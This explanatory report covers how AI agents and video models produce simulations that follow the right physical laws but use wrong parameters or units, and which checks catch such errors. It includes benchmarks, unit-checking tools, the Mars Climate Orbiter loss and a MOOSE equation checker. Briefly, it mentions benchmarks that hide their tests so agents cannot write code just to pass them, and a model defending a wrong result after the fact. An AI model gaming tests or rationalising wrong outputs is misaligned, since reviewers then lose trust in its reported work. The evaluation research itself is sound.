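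The model Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video produced the straightest line, but its slope implied an acceleration of 0.088 m/s². The real value, 9.81 m/s², is about 110 times larger. At 0.088 m/s², a ball would take almost five seconds to fall one metre, while a real one takes less than half a second. Playing a film of a real ball at about a tenth of normal speed would have the same effect, because slow motion changes the curve's scale but not its shape. Even this line was measurably less straight than the real ball's, and the other models' lines were worse. The closest acceleration from any model was 1.84 m/s².

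A swinging pendulum gave a similar result. Two of the generators, Wan-2.2 and Genie 3, produced motion that fit the pendulum equation almost perfectly (0.99 out of 1). But their pendulums took about 1.9 seconds to complete a swing, while the real one took 1.06 seconds. For small swings, a pendulum of the same length would be that slow if gravity were less than a third as strong.

The GAUGE prompts described each scene without asking for a particular value of gravity. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether a generator follows a request for one. They varied the physics described in prompts to three freely available models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, for example by setting the scene on the Moon or on Jupiter. They then recovered the parameter from the motion. As a control, they ran the same analysis on videos from an ordinary physics simulator. For those videos,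 the slope of recovered against requested values was 1.0001, where perfect agreement would give 1.

None of the three generators detectably followed the request. For an object falling under gravity, the slopes were −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025, all close to zero. The result depended instead on the seed, the number that sets the random starting point for a clip. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5, 15 or anything between. With another seed, it produced about 7.1. Each clip showed smooth, consistent motion, but the motion did not depend on the requested gravity, so the result is uninformative, like the diffusion run with the wrong D.

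The finding covers only clips in which the object moved in a way the software could track, and the models are not the latest in their families. Khanbayov and Kurban could firmly establish a lack of response only for LTX-Video's falling object, which mostly failed to fall at all. The other samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Unlike a coding agent's program, a video generator also has no line of code that sets gravity, so its output can drift from a stated value. These tests show that an AI system's output can follow the right form of a law with the wrong parameters, but we can't use them to estimate how often a coding agent will type the wrong number.

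### When the problem supplies the inputs

The models in the PRBench table are now old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that scores from older models reveal little about newer ones. Its example is Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, including running simulations and fitting models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% on it, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%.

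Tools have also reduced some kinds of numerical error. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a set of theoretical derivations, first without tools and then with algebra software and access to literature. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. Such tools help with algebra, but they help less when an input is wrong.

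The best results so far come from problems that state their inputs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less by adapting known techniques. Working alone with web search and code execution, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. It first appeared to have made several more errors, but the experts rechecked and found that those mistakes were in their own solutions.

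The one failure was on an unusual problem, which was to find an equation that generates a given curve. No other model solved it either. On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right and three other models got between 21 and 34.

Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so a correct method with wrong numbers received no credit. To make the answers easy to check, they turned symbolic results into numerical ones by adding values to the prompt. One problem asks how fast axions, which are hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into light inside a solid. The prompt gives the strength of the coupling between axions and light, the speed and mass of the axions, and two properties of the material, so the agent doesn't have to look up or estimate any of them.

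The problem does require a unit conversion. The prompt gives the coupling as 10⁻¹⁰ per gigaelectronvolt and the other energies in electronvolts, a unit a billion times smaller. The rate depends on the square of the coupling, so an agent that forgot to convert would be off by 18 orders of magnitude. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem, which suggests that it can handle the kind of conversion that GPT-4 got wrong, at least if the prompt spells out both units.

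Another problem in the set has no units, so the agent can't confuse centimetres with metres. It involves air or another fluid flowing over a flat plate. The prompt gives the flow's Reynolds number, a dimensionless number that compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and asks for a length as a fraction of the plate. Solving the problem requires a full numerical simulation. GPT-6 Astra solved this one too, so its success was not limited to pen-and-paper theory.

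Stating the inputs did not prevent every parameter error. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper online and used its initial data instead of the values in the prompt. It did not make this mistake with web search turned off. This is the only parameter error Chandra and colleagues describe among the four problems, out of 50, that Opus got wrong with web search. One in 50 is the closest available figure to a rate, but it comes from a single attempt at each problem and applies only when someone has already chosen the inputs.

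### When the agent has to choose them

The same models do much worse on open-ended research. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has 56 tasks built from projects that 42 physicists had carried out. An agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, sometimes with data files. It has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and deliver numerical results and a paper. Automated tests check the numbers, and a reviewing agent checks the work against the physicist's criteria.

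GPT-6 Astra took both tests with the same harness and effort setting, so comparing its two scores is fairer than comparing scores from different models.

| | Chandra and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A defined calculation | A research project |
| Human effort | About a day or less for a world expert | About 270 days on average for the original project |
| Inputs | Stated in the prompt where the answer needs them | Partly provided, partly left to the agent |
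| What counts as correct numbers | The final answer | Every automated test |
| GPT-6 Astra's success on the numbers | 98% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra's pass rate fell to 23% when You and colleagues also required a sound paper. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of any model, at 27%.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the projects. Suppose a project has 35 steps and an agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 35 right is 49%. Real steps are not independent, since an agent can notice a problem and go back, or carry an early mistake into later steps. In a group of linked problems, Chandra and colleagues saw the model GLM 5.3 make a sign error near the start that spread to later answers.

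Grading mistakes explain a little more of the gap. Physicists reviewed all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a slightly lower effort setting and found that nine, or about 5%, had been unfairly marked as failures. That is far too few to close the gap, though You et al. note that experts re-grading other benchmarks had traced many failures to the graders.

The same review gives the best evidence about why recent agents fail. Few of the runs originally marked as failures failed because of a physics mistake, such as a wrong calculation or a misunderstood concept. Reviewers cited a lack of rigorous reasoning in 48% of these 143 runs, missing expert intuition in 34% and problems with the literature in 27%. A run could have several faults. A typical lapse in rigour was a check that relied on the assumption it was supposed to test.

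The reviewers' list of failure types has no entry for wrong inputs, but they mention several in their notes. Three runs modelled a battery cell with too coarse a mesh and badly chosen prefactors (multiplying constants) for its transport and reaction rates. The resulting models did not work at other currents and temperatures. Two runs on a lithium-conducting crystal started from atomic coordinates with no traceable source. Three runs on pulsar timing applied a standard threshold without checking that it suited the data.

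*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer reproduction benchmark covering several sciences, shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit across 93 tasks but fully reproduced only 14% of them. PRBench had no complete successes, but the two benchmarks use different papers and rules.

Two FrontierPhysics tasks also produced the kind of uninformative results that a bad parameter can cause. In a task on soldering circuit boards, the agents' risk scores for two common defects did not change even under clearly risky conditions. In another, the agents had to measure a characteristic distance between galaxies left by sound waves in the early universe. Their programs output a precise distance every time, even from data with no trace of those waves.

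## Which checks catch errors of units and scale?

A reviewer can use the submission alone to check whether the units in the equations match, whether the run conserves mass, and whether the code gives the right answer in simple cases. The error in the diffusion coefficient D passes all of these checks. Catching it requires outside information, such as a published value of D.

### Dimensional analysis

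Every term in an equation must have the same dimensions, meaning the same combination of length, time, mass and so on. The equation D c'' = k c can be checked by replacing each symbol with its units. D is in square metres per second and c'' is in concentration per square metre, so the left side is in concentration per second. k is in units of 1/second, so k c is also in concentration per second and the equation passes.

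Dimensional analysis takes a minute and catches many slips in algebra. If the agent had written the Damköhler number as kL/D instead of kL²/D, the result would have units of "per metre", and the hyperbolic cosine of a quantity with units is undefined. Dimensional analysis misses a missing factor of 2 or a flipped sign, because neither changes the units. It also misses wrong values, including those caused by confusing square centimetres per second with square metres per second, because the two units have the same dimensions and the analysis doesn't check the numbers in front of them.

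### Software that carries units with numbers

Most scientific code stores D as a bare number. Some languages and libraries also store its unit and check it in every operation. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives an example in which the compiler accepts F − ma (force minus mass times acceleration) but rejects the same expression with velocity in place of acceleration.

*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a language that lets a programmer add two lengths only if both are in the same unit. Otherwise the programmer must ask for a conversion. The conversion factors can be wrong too, so the language checks them against each other. Suppose someone declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and, through a typing mistake, a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting a yard to metres then gives 0.9 directly but 0.9144 by way of feet. Allen's checker detects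 the conflict and rejects the declarations.

Unit errors are common in working code. Allen cites a survey that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. In *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), researchers applied a checker called CamFort to a widely used weather model with over half a million lines of code. After they labelled the units in 18 places, CamFort led them to an equation that was meant to convert grams to micrograms but multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small.

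Few scientists use tools that check units in code. Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification*, attribute this partly to the work of labelling code with units. They estimate that a program of over a million lines, such as the UK Met Office's weather and climate model, would need about 100,000 unit specifications. An AI agent writing a new simulation has no existing code to label, so the added work is small.

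Software that tracks units prevents the diffusion slip only if the agent enters the value with the unit given in its source. If the agent types "10⁻⁵ cm²/s", as in the source, the software converts it to 10⁻⁹ m²/s. But the software also accepts "10⁻⁵ m²/s", so a reviewer still has to compare the unit with the source.

### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes one of the best-known unit errors in engineering, which happened where one program passed numbers to another.

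The spacecraft left Earth in December 1998. It controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum, partly because sunlight pushed unevenly on its lopsided solar array. It occasionally fired small thrusters to remove this momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know the size of each push. The specification for the data file called for newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-force-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

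Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over nine months. The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometres. NASA permanently lost contact with it, and calculations with the corrected units later put its closest approach at 57 kilometres.

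Dimensional analysis would not have caught the error in the file, because both units measure force multiplied by time. A rough comparison with typical values might also have missed it, because a factor of 4.45 is less than one order of magnitude. But the spacecraft's own computer also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. According to NASA, comparing those results with the tracking data early on "might have uncovered the units problem".

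There were also warning signs. For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files because of formatting errors. When they began using them in April 1999, they saw in less than a week that the files understated the thrusters' effect. This was hard to confirm because they measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. Estimates based on Doppler data alone repeatedly put the path closer to Mars than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference.

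The way the project was organised made this worse. The navigators discussed the problem by e-mail instead of using the project's formal system for tracking anomalies. They had joined shortly before launch, had not helped test the ground software, and belonged to an operation running three missions at once. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path, but nobody had prepared one. NASA (2009) later attributed the failure to act to an incomplete understanding of the spacecraft's design and poor communication between teams.

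Like the navigators, a reviewer of a simulation may have two calculations that disagree by a factor of a few, neither of them obviously absurd. The disagreement is worth explaining before the reviewer accepts the result.

### Comparing inputs with reference values

The most direct check is to look up each input. Small molecules in water have diffusion coefficients around 10⁻⁹ m²/s, so a value of 10⁻⁵ stands out.

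The table has to be for the right material, though. In air, 10⁻⁵ m²/s is an ordinary diffusion coefficient, so an automatic rule that accepted any value found in nature would miss the error.

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in a test of AI models. Eight models wrote 240 input files for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. For each task, the researchers listed target values and tolerances for the key parameters.

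A reference table could catch several of the errors. Some files set the lattice constant, the distance at which a crystal's pattern repeats, to 1 ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres), when the values for the metals in the tasks are roughly 3.3 to 4 ångströms. Other files had time steps wrong by orders of magnitude. Holbrook and colleagues think the models used generic values when they had to work out a number that depended on the material or the units.

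One task involved a projectile travelling at 2 kilometres per second. Many files gave its speed as 2000, which is correct in metres per second, but the simulation used ångströms per picosecond, so the value should have been 20. With a value of 2000, the projectile would have travelled at 200 kilometres per second. This is the same kind of mistake as the diffusion error. Only one of the 80 files for this task was entirely correct, although most of the failures had other causes, such as badly defined regions or forces between atoms.

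A strict comparison can also reject good work. In a follow-up test, Claude Opus 4.7 started its atoms at 600 kelvin in a simulation that was supposed to run at 300, and an expert accepted the file. Atoms that begin in a perfect crystal soon lose about half their kinetic energy to stretching the bonds between them, so starting at twice the target temperature is sensible.

### Hand estimates and dimensionless numbers

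A reviewer can also estimate what the simulation should show. In one dimension, the average squared distance that a diffusing molecule travels in time t is 2Dt, so crossing a layer of thickness L takes about L²/2D. (The earlier estimate of a tenth of a second left out the 2.) Crossing 10 micrometres of water should therefore take about 0.05 seconds, but the value of D in the faulty code gives 5 microseconds.

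The estimate catches the error only if the reviewer gets D from an independent source. A reviewer who copies D from the submission will also get 5 microseconds and miss the error.

Everyday experience can reveal an error of scale without a reference table. With the wrong diffusion coefficient D, a dissolved substance would spread a centimetre through still water in about five seconds, when it actually takes about 14 hours. Sugar left at the bottom of an unstirred cup of tea spreads slowly, so 14 hours is the closer figure.

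*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives two estimation methods, written as prompts for AI models, that people can also use. One is to scale up or down from a similar quantity whose size you know. The other is to take the square root of the product of a lower and an upper bound on the answer. For a small molecule in water, D must be below its value in a gas, about 10⁻⁵, because molecules in a liquid are packed together, and above the value for a very large protein complex in water, about 10⁻¹¹. The square root of the product is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high but close enough to cast serious doubt on 10⁻⁵.

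It is best to make the estimate before looking at the output, because it is easy to justify whatever number appeared afterwards. Claude did this when it defended a graphene growth rate that was 200 times too high.

A related check is to calculate dimensionless numbers. With the wrong D, Da runs from only 0.00001 to 0.01 across the four candidate reaction rates, so none of the reactions comes close to using up the substance. A reviewer should ask why, since the study was supposed to find out which reactions do. The low values don't prove that an input is wrong, because a layer with these values could exist.

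Checking dimensionless ratios is most useful for simulations with many inputs. Under the Pi theorem, any dimensionally consistent relation between quantities can be written using only their dimensionless combinations. A reviewer can therefore check a shorter list of ratios instead of every input, but errors in two inputs can cancel inside a ratio and go unnoticed.

### Limiting cases, conservation laws and sensitivity tests

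We know the answer in advance in some extreme cases. If k is zero, nothing uses up the substance, so the share at the far face must be 100%. If Da is small, the share must be close to 1 − Da/2. The faulty run has Da = 0.001 and gives 99.95%, so it passes this check.

Limiting cases are good at catching coding mistakes, but a wrong parameter can make them less effective. Suppose the code also has a flipped sign, so that the reaction creates the substance. With the right D and k = 100, the program would report a share of about −100%, which is impossible because a concentration can't be negative. With the wrong D, the reaction has so little effect that the program would report 100.05% when the correct solution for that D is 99.95%, and a reviewer could easily dismiss the difference as rounding.

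Conservation checks can also miss these errors. Once the diffusion profile has settled, the amount of substance entering the layer each second must equal the amount that the reaction removes. The faulty code meets this condition because it solves the right equation with the wrong number in it. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulations of three-dimensional scenes, warns that a simulation can pass some of its physics tests without behaving as the task described.

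*WorldSolver* (2026) tests simulations against physical laws, such as conservation of mass and the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other, without telling the AI agent which laws it will test. Half of a program's score comes from these tests and half from an AI model's judgment of how the result looks, and a program that fails to run gets zero. Hiding the laws stops agents from writing code just to satisfy the tests, but it doesn't help catch wrong parameters, since a liquid with the wrong viscosity still conserves mass. Only the AI model's visual judgment could catch that the liquid looks too thick.

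In a sensitivity test, the reviewer changes one input at a time and reruns the simulation to see which inputs matter. When k is 100 and D is correct, raising D by 10% raises the share from 8.5% to 9.8%, so D is important and needs a good source. When D is wrong, the same change moves the share by less than 0.005 percentage points, so a reviewer who used the test to decide which inputs to look up would put D near the bottom of the list.

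Varying the quantity under study is more useful. In the faulty run, raising k from 1 to 1,000 per second changes the share by half a percentage point. This shows that the simulation can't distinguish the reactions, but not which input is wrong.

### The diffusion slip under each check

The most thorough check is for a second person to start from the question, find the inputs and write new code. It catches the slip as long as that person does not copy D from the submission. The table lists this and the other checks in rough order of the effort they take a reviewer.

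| Check | Result for the diffusion run | Catches the slip? | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensional analysis | Both sides are a concentration per second | No | A minute or two |
| Reference table | D in water is about 10⁻⁹ m²/s and the code has 10⁻⁵ | Yes | A few minutes per input |
| Hand estimate of the crossing time | 0.05 seconds, against 5 microseconds with the code's D | Yes, if D comes from outside | A few minutes |
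| Dimensionless number | Da = 0.001, so the reaction hardly matters | Raises a doubt | A few minutes |
| Conservation law | Inflow equals the amount used up | No | Minutes if the logs record both |
| Limiting case | 99.95%, as expected for small Da | No | One or two reruns |
| Sensitivity test | Share stays above 99% when D changes tenfold either way | No, but varying k raises a doubt | Several reruns |
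| Unit-carrying software | 10⁻⁵ cm²/s becomes 10⁻⁹ m²/s | Yes, if the source's unit goes in too | Low for new code, high for old |
| Independent recalculation | 8.5% instead of 99.95% | Yes, if D comes from outside | Hours to weeks |

The faulty run passes every internal check because it correctly simulates a different system. A diffusion coefficient of 10⁻⁵ m²/s is normal in air, so the code accurately describes a vapour crossing a 10-micrometre layer of gas. Nothing in its arithmetic shows that the layer was supposed to be water. Song and colleagues' verifier, which compares the code with the intended equations, would not catch the error either if those equations came with the same coefficient. Unless the submission contradicts itself, at least one check has to use knowledge from outside it.

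A reviewer with ten minutes should therefore start with the inputs. The reviewer should copy out the three or four numbers that the conclusion depends on, with their units, using the code as the source because that is what ran. Each number should then be looked up for the right material. In the diffusion example, the first lookup would reveal the error. If time remains, the reviewer can use the looked-up values to estimate a time scale or a dimensionless number and compare it with the run. Conservation laws and limiting cases can wait, since they mostly test whether the code solves its equations rather than whether the numbers are right.

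### How well do language models handle units and estimates?

If AI models made these checks themselves, reviewers would have less to do. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, has solved a research problem that required converting between energy units that differ by a factor of a billion. The more detailed tests of unit conversion discussed here cover much smaller models.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems built from freely downloadable models on simple word problems written in several equivalent forms, for example with a length in metres or in centimetres. On the versions with converted units, four systems got between 97% and 99.9% right. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, got 70%.

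In one problem, Mistral Small 4 had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but gave its answer as 3,630 metres. Of its 301 wrong answers on converted units, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Atta-Duncan had switched off the model's extended reasoning, and it typically answered in about a dozen tokens (words or pieces of words), so it might have done better with more working.

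The error rate also depended heavily on the type of problem. Mistral Small 4 got 98% right when it had to combine two volumes but only 44% when it had to multiply a length. A few spot checks of a model's unit conversions could therefore make it look more accurate than it is.

Atta-Duncan then tested whether disagreement between answers could reveal errors. He put each question to a system in three forms: the original, one with a quantity written as a fraction, and one with different units or, for some problems, a percentage. He flagged any case where the three answers were not all the same. Across 1,200 decisions, this produced 122 flags, of which 121 were false alarms. Rewording the questions without changing the numbers or units produced only 15 flags. The systems rarely made mistakes on these problems, so the check had few errors to catch and might be more useful on harder ones.

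Automatic graders can also misread numbers. Atta-Duncan's original grading program did not recognise scientific notation written with a multiplication sign, such as 1.494 × 10⁴. On problems stated in scientific notation, it accepted between 0.5% and 35% of the systems' answers. After he corrected for this, the scores rose to between 89% and 99.6%. A grader looking for errors of scale needs to rule out misread notation first.

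*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) may help explain why small models make unit errors. In the study, seven models had to pick the larger of two quantities given in different units. As its title indicates, the models relied on separate rules of thumb for the number and for the unit. A rule based only on the number would wrongly pick 330 centimetres over 5 metres.

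Order-of-magnitude estimation has been used as a test for longer. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all now old, on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate from limited information. Their performance varied with the type of problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that averaging the estimates of several models improves them less than one might hope, because small models tend to be wrong about the same items. Averaging would likewise not correct a diffusion coefficient that several models all wrongly give as 10⁻⁵.

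### Agents that check their own simulations

Several research groups have built checks into the agents that write simulations. Holbrook and colleagues gave two Claude models a tool that checked the syntax of a LAMMPS file and ran it for ten steps. Five of the six resulting files were fully correct, including one for the projectile task. In the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied by the lattice spacing one time too many, which made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The tool could not detect this error, but an expert reviewer did. Checking a picture of the system or its temperature and pressure would also have revealed it.

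*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) gave one agent the job of trying to prove each simulation wrong. The main test case was grain growth in copper. Metal consists of small crystals, called grains, and when it is hot the larger grains grow while the smaller ones disappear. The agent checked whether the run had finished, whether it had started with the requested number of grains, whether that number only ever fell, and whether it fell at the rate theory predicts. Of 25 tasks, 15 passed every check.

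Four of the failures involved a clear parameter error. The program that wrote the input files used placeholder constants instead of copper's real properties, which made the grain boundaries orders of magnitude too mobile. Manna and colleagues give two different accounts of what happened next. In one, the solver broke down on its first step. In the other, the number of grains fell as expected in all four runs, and three runs followed the predicted law, but none finished in the time allowed. Either way, the runs failed because they did not finish. None of the tests compared the constants with those of copper, so a milder error might have passed.

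The paper's strongest result has the same limit. Manna and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at different temperatures and calculated the activation energy from how much faster the grains grew when hotter. After correcting for the small size of the simulated samples, they got 0.228 electronvolts, compared with the 0.230 they had put in. This is good evidence that the system solves its equations correctly, but not that 0.230 is right for copper. If an agent had entered 0.460 instead, a working simulation would have returned about 0.460.

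*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes an agent that automates mathematical checks. Before a simulation runs, the agent tests whether the problem has a single, stable solution and whether the chosen method will converge to it. Afterwards, it bounds the numerical error. On 134 test cases, this reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5%. On 72 problems from outside scientists, the success rate was 89% with the agent and 53% without it.

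These large gains suggest that many silent failures come from poor numerical methods. But the error bound assumes that the specification is correct, as Yang acknowledges. A language model writes that specification, including all the physical parameters. If the specification contained a D of 10⁻⁵ m²/s, the Judge could certify the answer of 99.95% to many decimal places.

Internal checks work better when the calculation uses measurements. One of Yang's examples reconstructs an image from a CT scan, which combines X-ray views from many angles. Without the Judge, the system assumed that the scanner had covered 360 degrees when it had covered 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values where none should exist. The scan data contained information about the true range, so the wrong assumption conflicted with the data. The diffusion run uses no measured data, so a wrong D can't produce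 this kind of conflict.

Agents can also misjudge when a check is necessary. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), one AI model wrote code for how materials deform and another inspected it. The researchers gave the inspecting model tools to test the code numerically but told it to use them only when unsure. Claude Opus followed this instruction, and in a handful of cases it skipped the tests because it was confident in a wrong judgment. Taverniers and colleagues warn that a model correcting one part of an input file can also break parts that already worked. It is safer to make every check compulsory and to repeat them all after each repair.

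## Can the physics in AI-written code be checked without running it?

Some simulation platforms let a reviewer read the equations directly from the file that the AI system wrote. One is MOOSE, the open-source platform on which Song and colleagues ran their five wrong diffusion problems. Instead of programming a solver, a MOOSE user lists objects in an input file, and each object adds a known term to the equations. Song and colleagues' checking program collects these terms and compares them with what the user asked for, without running the simulation or relying on a language model's judgment.

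### Reading the equations from an input file

MOOSE uses the finite element method. It multiplies the equation by a test function ψ, integrates over the whole region, and looks for a solution that makes the total zero for every choice of ψ. One of Song and colleagues' examples is fluid seeping through porous rock, from a face at a pressure of one million pascals to a face at zero. For the pressure p, the condition is:

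∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ)∇p dV − ∫ ψ (K/μ)∇p · n dS = 0

Here K is the rock's permeability (how easily fluid passes through it), μ is the fluid's viscosity, ∇ is the rate of change in space, and n points out of the rock. The first integral covers the volume and the second covers the surface.

One object in the file, called a kernel, supplies the volume integral. Two boundary objects fix the pressures at the ends. The file has no object for the other faces, so it adds no surface integral there, which effectively seals them. Another line sets K/μ to 10⁻⁹, from a permeability of 10⁻¹² m² and a viscosity of 10⁻³ pascal-seconds. The checker can therefore reduce the file to a flow term with a coefficient of 10⁻⁹, a pressure at each end, and a steady state.

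If a model enters the permeability, 10⁻¹², without dividing it by the viscosity, the checker compares 10⁻¹² with the correct value, 10⁻⁹, and marks the coefficient as violated. A plot of the pressure would not reveal the mistake, because the pressure falls in a straight line from one end of the rock to the other whatever the coefficient is. But the simulated flow through the rock would be a thousand times too small.

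The checker puts both lists into a standard form before comparing them, so that two diffusion terms with half the coefficient each count as one term with the full coefficient. It then marks each comparison as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Two numbers agree only if they differ by less than about one part in a million. A comparison is unresolved if, for example, the file contains an object that the checker doesn't recognize or takes a coefficient from a table of values. A file with any unresolved comparison can't get a clean verdict.

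This works because MOOSE files list the equations term by term. Song and colleagues think the same approach would work for several other packages, including FEniCS and FreeFEM. It would be harder for OpenFOAM, a popular fluid dynamics package, which doesn't expose its terms this way. Many agents write ordinary Python scripts, which can spread one term over several loops and functions.

### How often do files that run contain the wrong physics?

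Song and colleagues wrote MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests. They cover heat conduction, flow through porous rock, the bending and permanent deformation of solids, and the growth of different phases in a material. The requests use ordinary engineering language and don't name any MOOSE objects. Each comes with a reference file written by an expert.

Three models wrote one file per request, with no feedback and no second attempt.

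| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Ran with a confirmed violation | Ran with every check satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |

The remaining files that ran had only unresolved items. The test for running was lenient, since a file passed if MOOSE began solving or went two seconds without an error. But among files that ran to completion, the share with violations was almost the same, at 39% to 56%.

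In a second setting, each model wrote a structured list of what the request asked for before writing the file. This made little difference to GPT-5.4, which had a violation rate of 57%. The newer GPT-6 Sol did worse, with violations in 97 of its 143 runnable files (68%). GPT-6.1 Terra had far fewer, in 40 of 133 (30%). Song and colleagues turned reasoning off for all the OpenAI models, so these rates probably overstate how often these models fail in normal use.

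Of the 180 runnable files with violations in the first setting, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. Coefficients were wrong in about 70% of the violating files from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but in only 31% of those from Claude Sonnet, which more often got the boundaries wrong. The models had instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never to substitute 1.0 or another default.

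These figures also give a rough rate for errors in numbers. About 30% of the three models' 348 runnable files had at least one wrong coefficient, even though the requests stated the values. Claude Opus 5.5 made one known parameter error in 50 theoretical physics problems, but it was a stronger model and could run code before answering. The 30% also includes some implementation mistakes. For example, if a model reverses the sign of a reaction term, the checker records a wrong coefficient.

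### How reliable is the checker?

Comparing files word for word would flag many harmless differences. To test whether the checker avoided this problem, Song and colleagues rewrote the expert files without changing the physics, for example by renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two. The checker gave the same verdict for all 962 rewritten files. A simpler program that compared objects and their settings one by one flagged 742 of them.

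They then made 1,313 changes that did alter the physics. The checker accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved, and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18. When the change was doubling a coefficient, which they did in 120 files, the checker flagged 111 and left nine unresolved.

Those tests show that the checker detects differences, but a difference may not change the simulation's results. Song and colleagues therefore ran the three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert's at fixed points. Only 120 of the 294 files finished and could be compared. Most of the others failed, could not be matched to the expert's variables, or covered a different region or length of time.

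Of the 63 comparable files with violations, 56 were off by more than 1%. The median error was 193% of the size of the correct solution, whereas a file that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. Of the 48 files that satisfied every check, six were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 0.004%.

The exceptions help explain what the checker can and can't detect. One model described a stretched elastic bar using a diffusion equation. The checker flagged it, but this was a false alarm because the diffusion and elasticity equations are mathematically equivalent in one dimension. Another model assigned a diffusion coefficient to a setting that MOOSE ignores. That was a real error, but it didn't affect the result because the concentration in that problem was the same everywhere.

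Two files passed every check and were still off by about 100%. Both described a substance that diffuses and reacts, as in the example of the 10-micrometre layer. Such a substance fades over a distance of roughly √(D/k), about 0.3 millimetres in these problems. The models' grids had points one or two millimetres apart, and the expert's grids were coarser still, so neither calculation captured the drop in concentration. The checker doesn't assess the grid, but a reviewer could have found the problem by calculating √(D/k) by hand and comparing it with the grid spacing.

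### When the specification is wrong

In the benchmark, the checker compares each file with an expert's reference. A user with a new problem has no such reference, so the checker needs a specification based on the user's request. Song and colleagues tested using a language model to write that specification.

Each of seven models read the request, wrote its own specification, and then wrote an input file. It then got one chance to repair the file, with one of three kinds of feedback:

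- an instruction to check the file against the request and the specification
- the log from running the file in MOOSE
- the checker's list of differences between the file and the specification

Song and colleagues scored each repaired file from 0 to 1 against the expert's reference. The score is the weighted share of checks that the file satisfies. They later repeated the experiment for four of the models, using the expert's specification instead of the model's own. The table shows how much higher or lower the files scored with the checker's list than with the instruction to self-check.

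| Model | With the model's own specification | With the expert's specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.024 | +0.025 |

Three of these models did better without the checker's help when they used their own specifications. They had misread the request when writing the specifications, but had still written some parts of the file correctly. The checker reported those parts as violations because they disagreed with the specification, and the models changed them to match. This accounts for 28 of the 35 cases in which the checker's list made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, and 30 of 54 for GPT-5.4. When the models checked their own work against the same faulty specifications, they almost never made this mistake.

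Running the files would not have exposed the damage. For all four models in the table, more files ran after repair with the checker's list than after a self-check (143 versus 138 for GPT-5.4).

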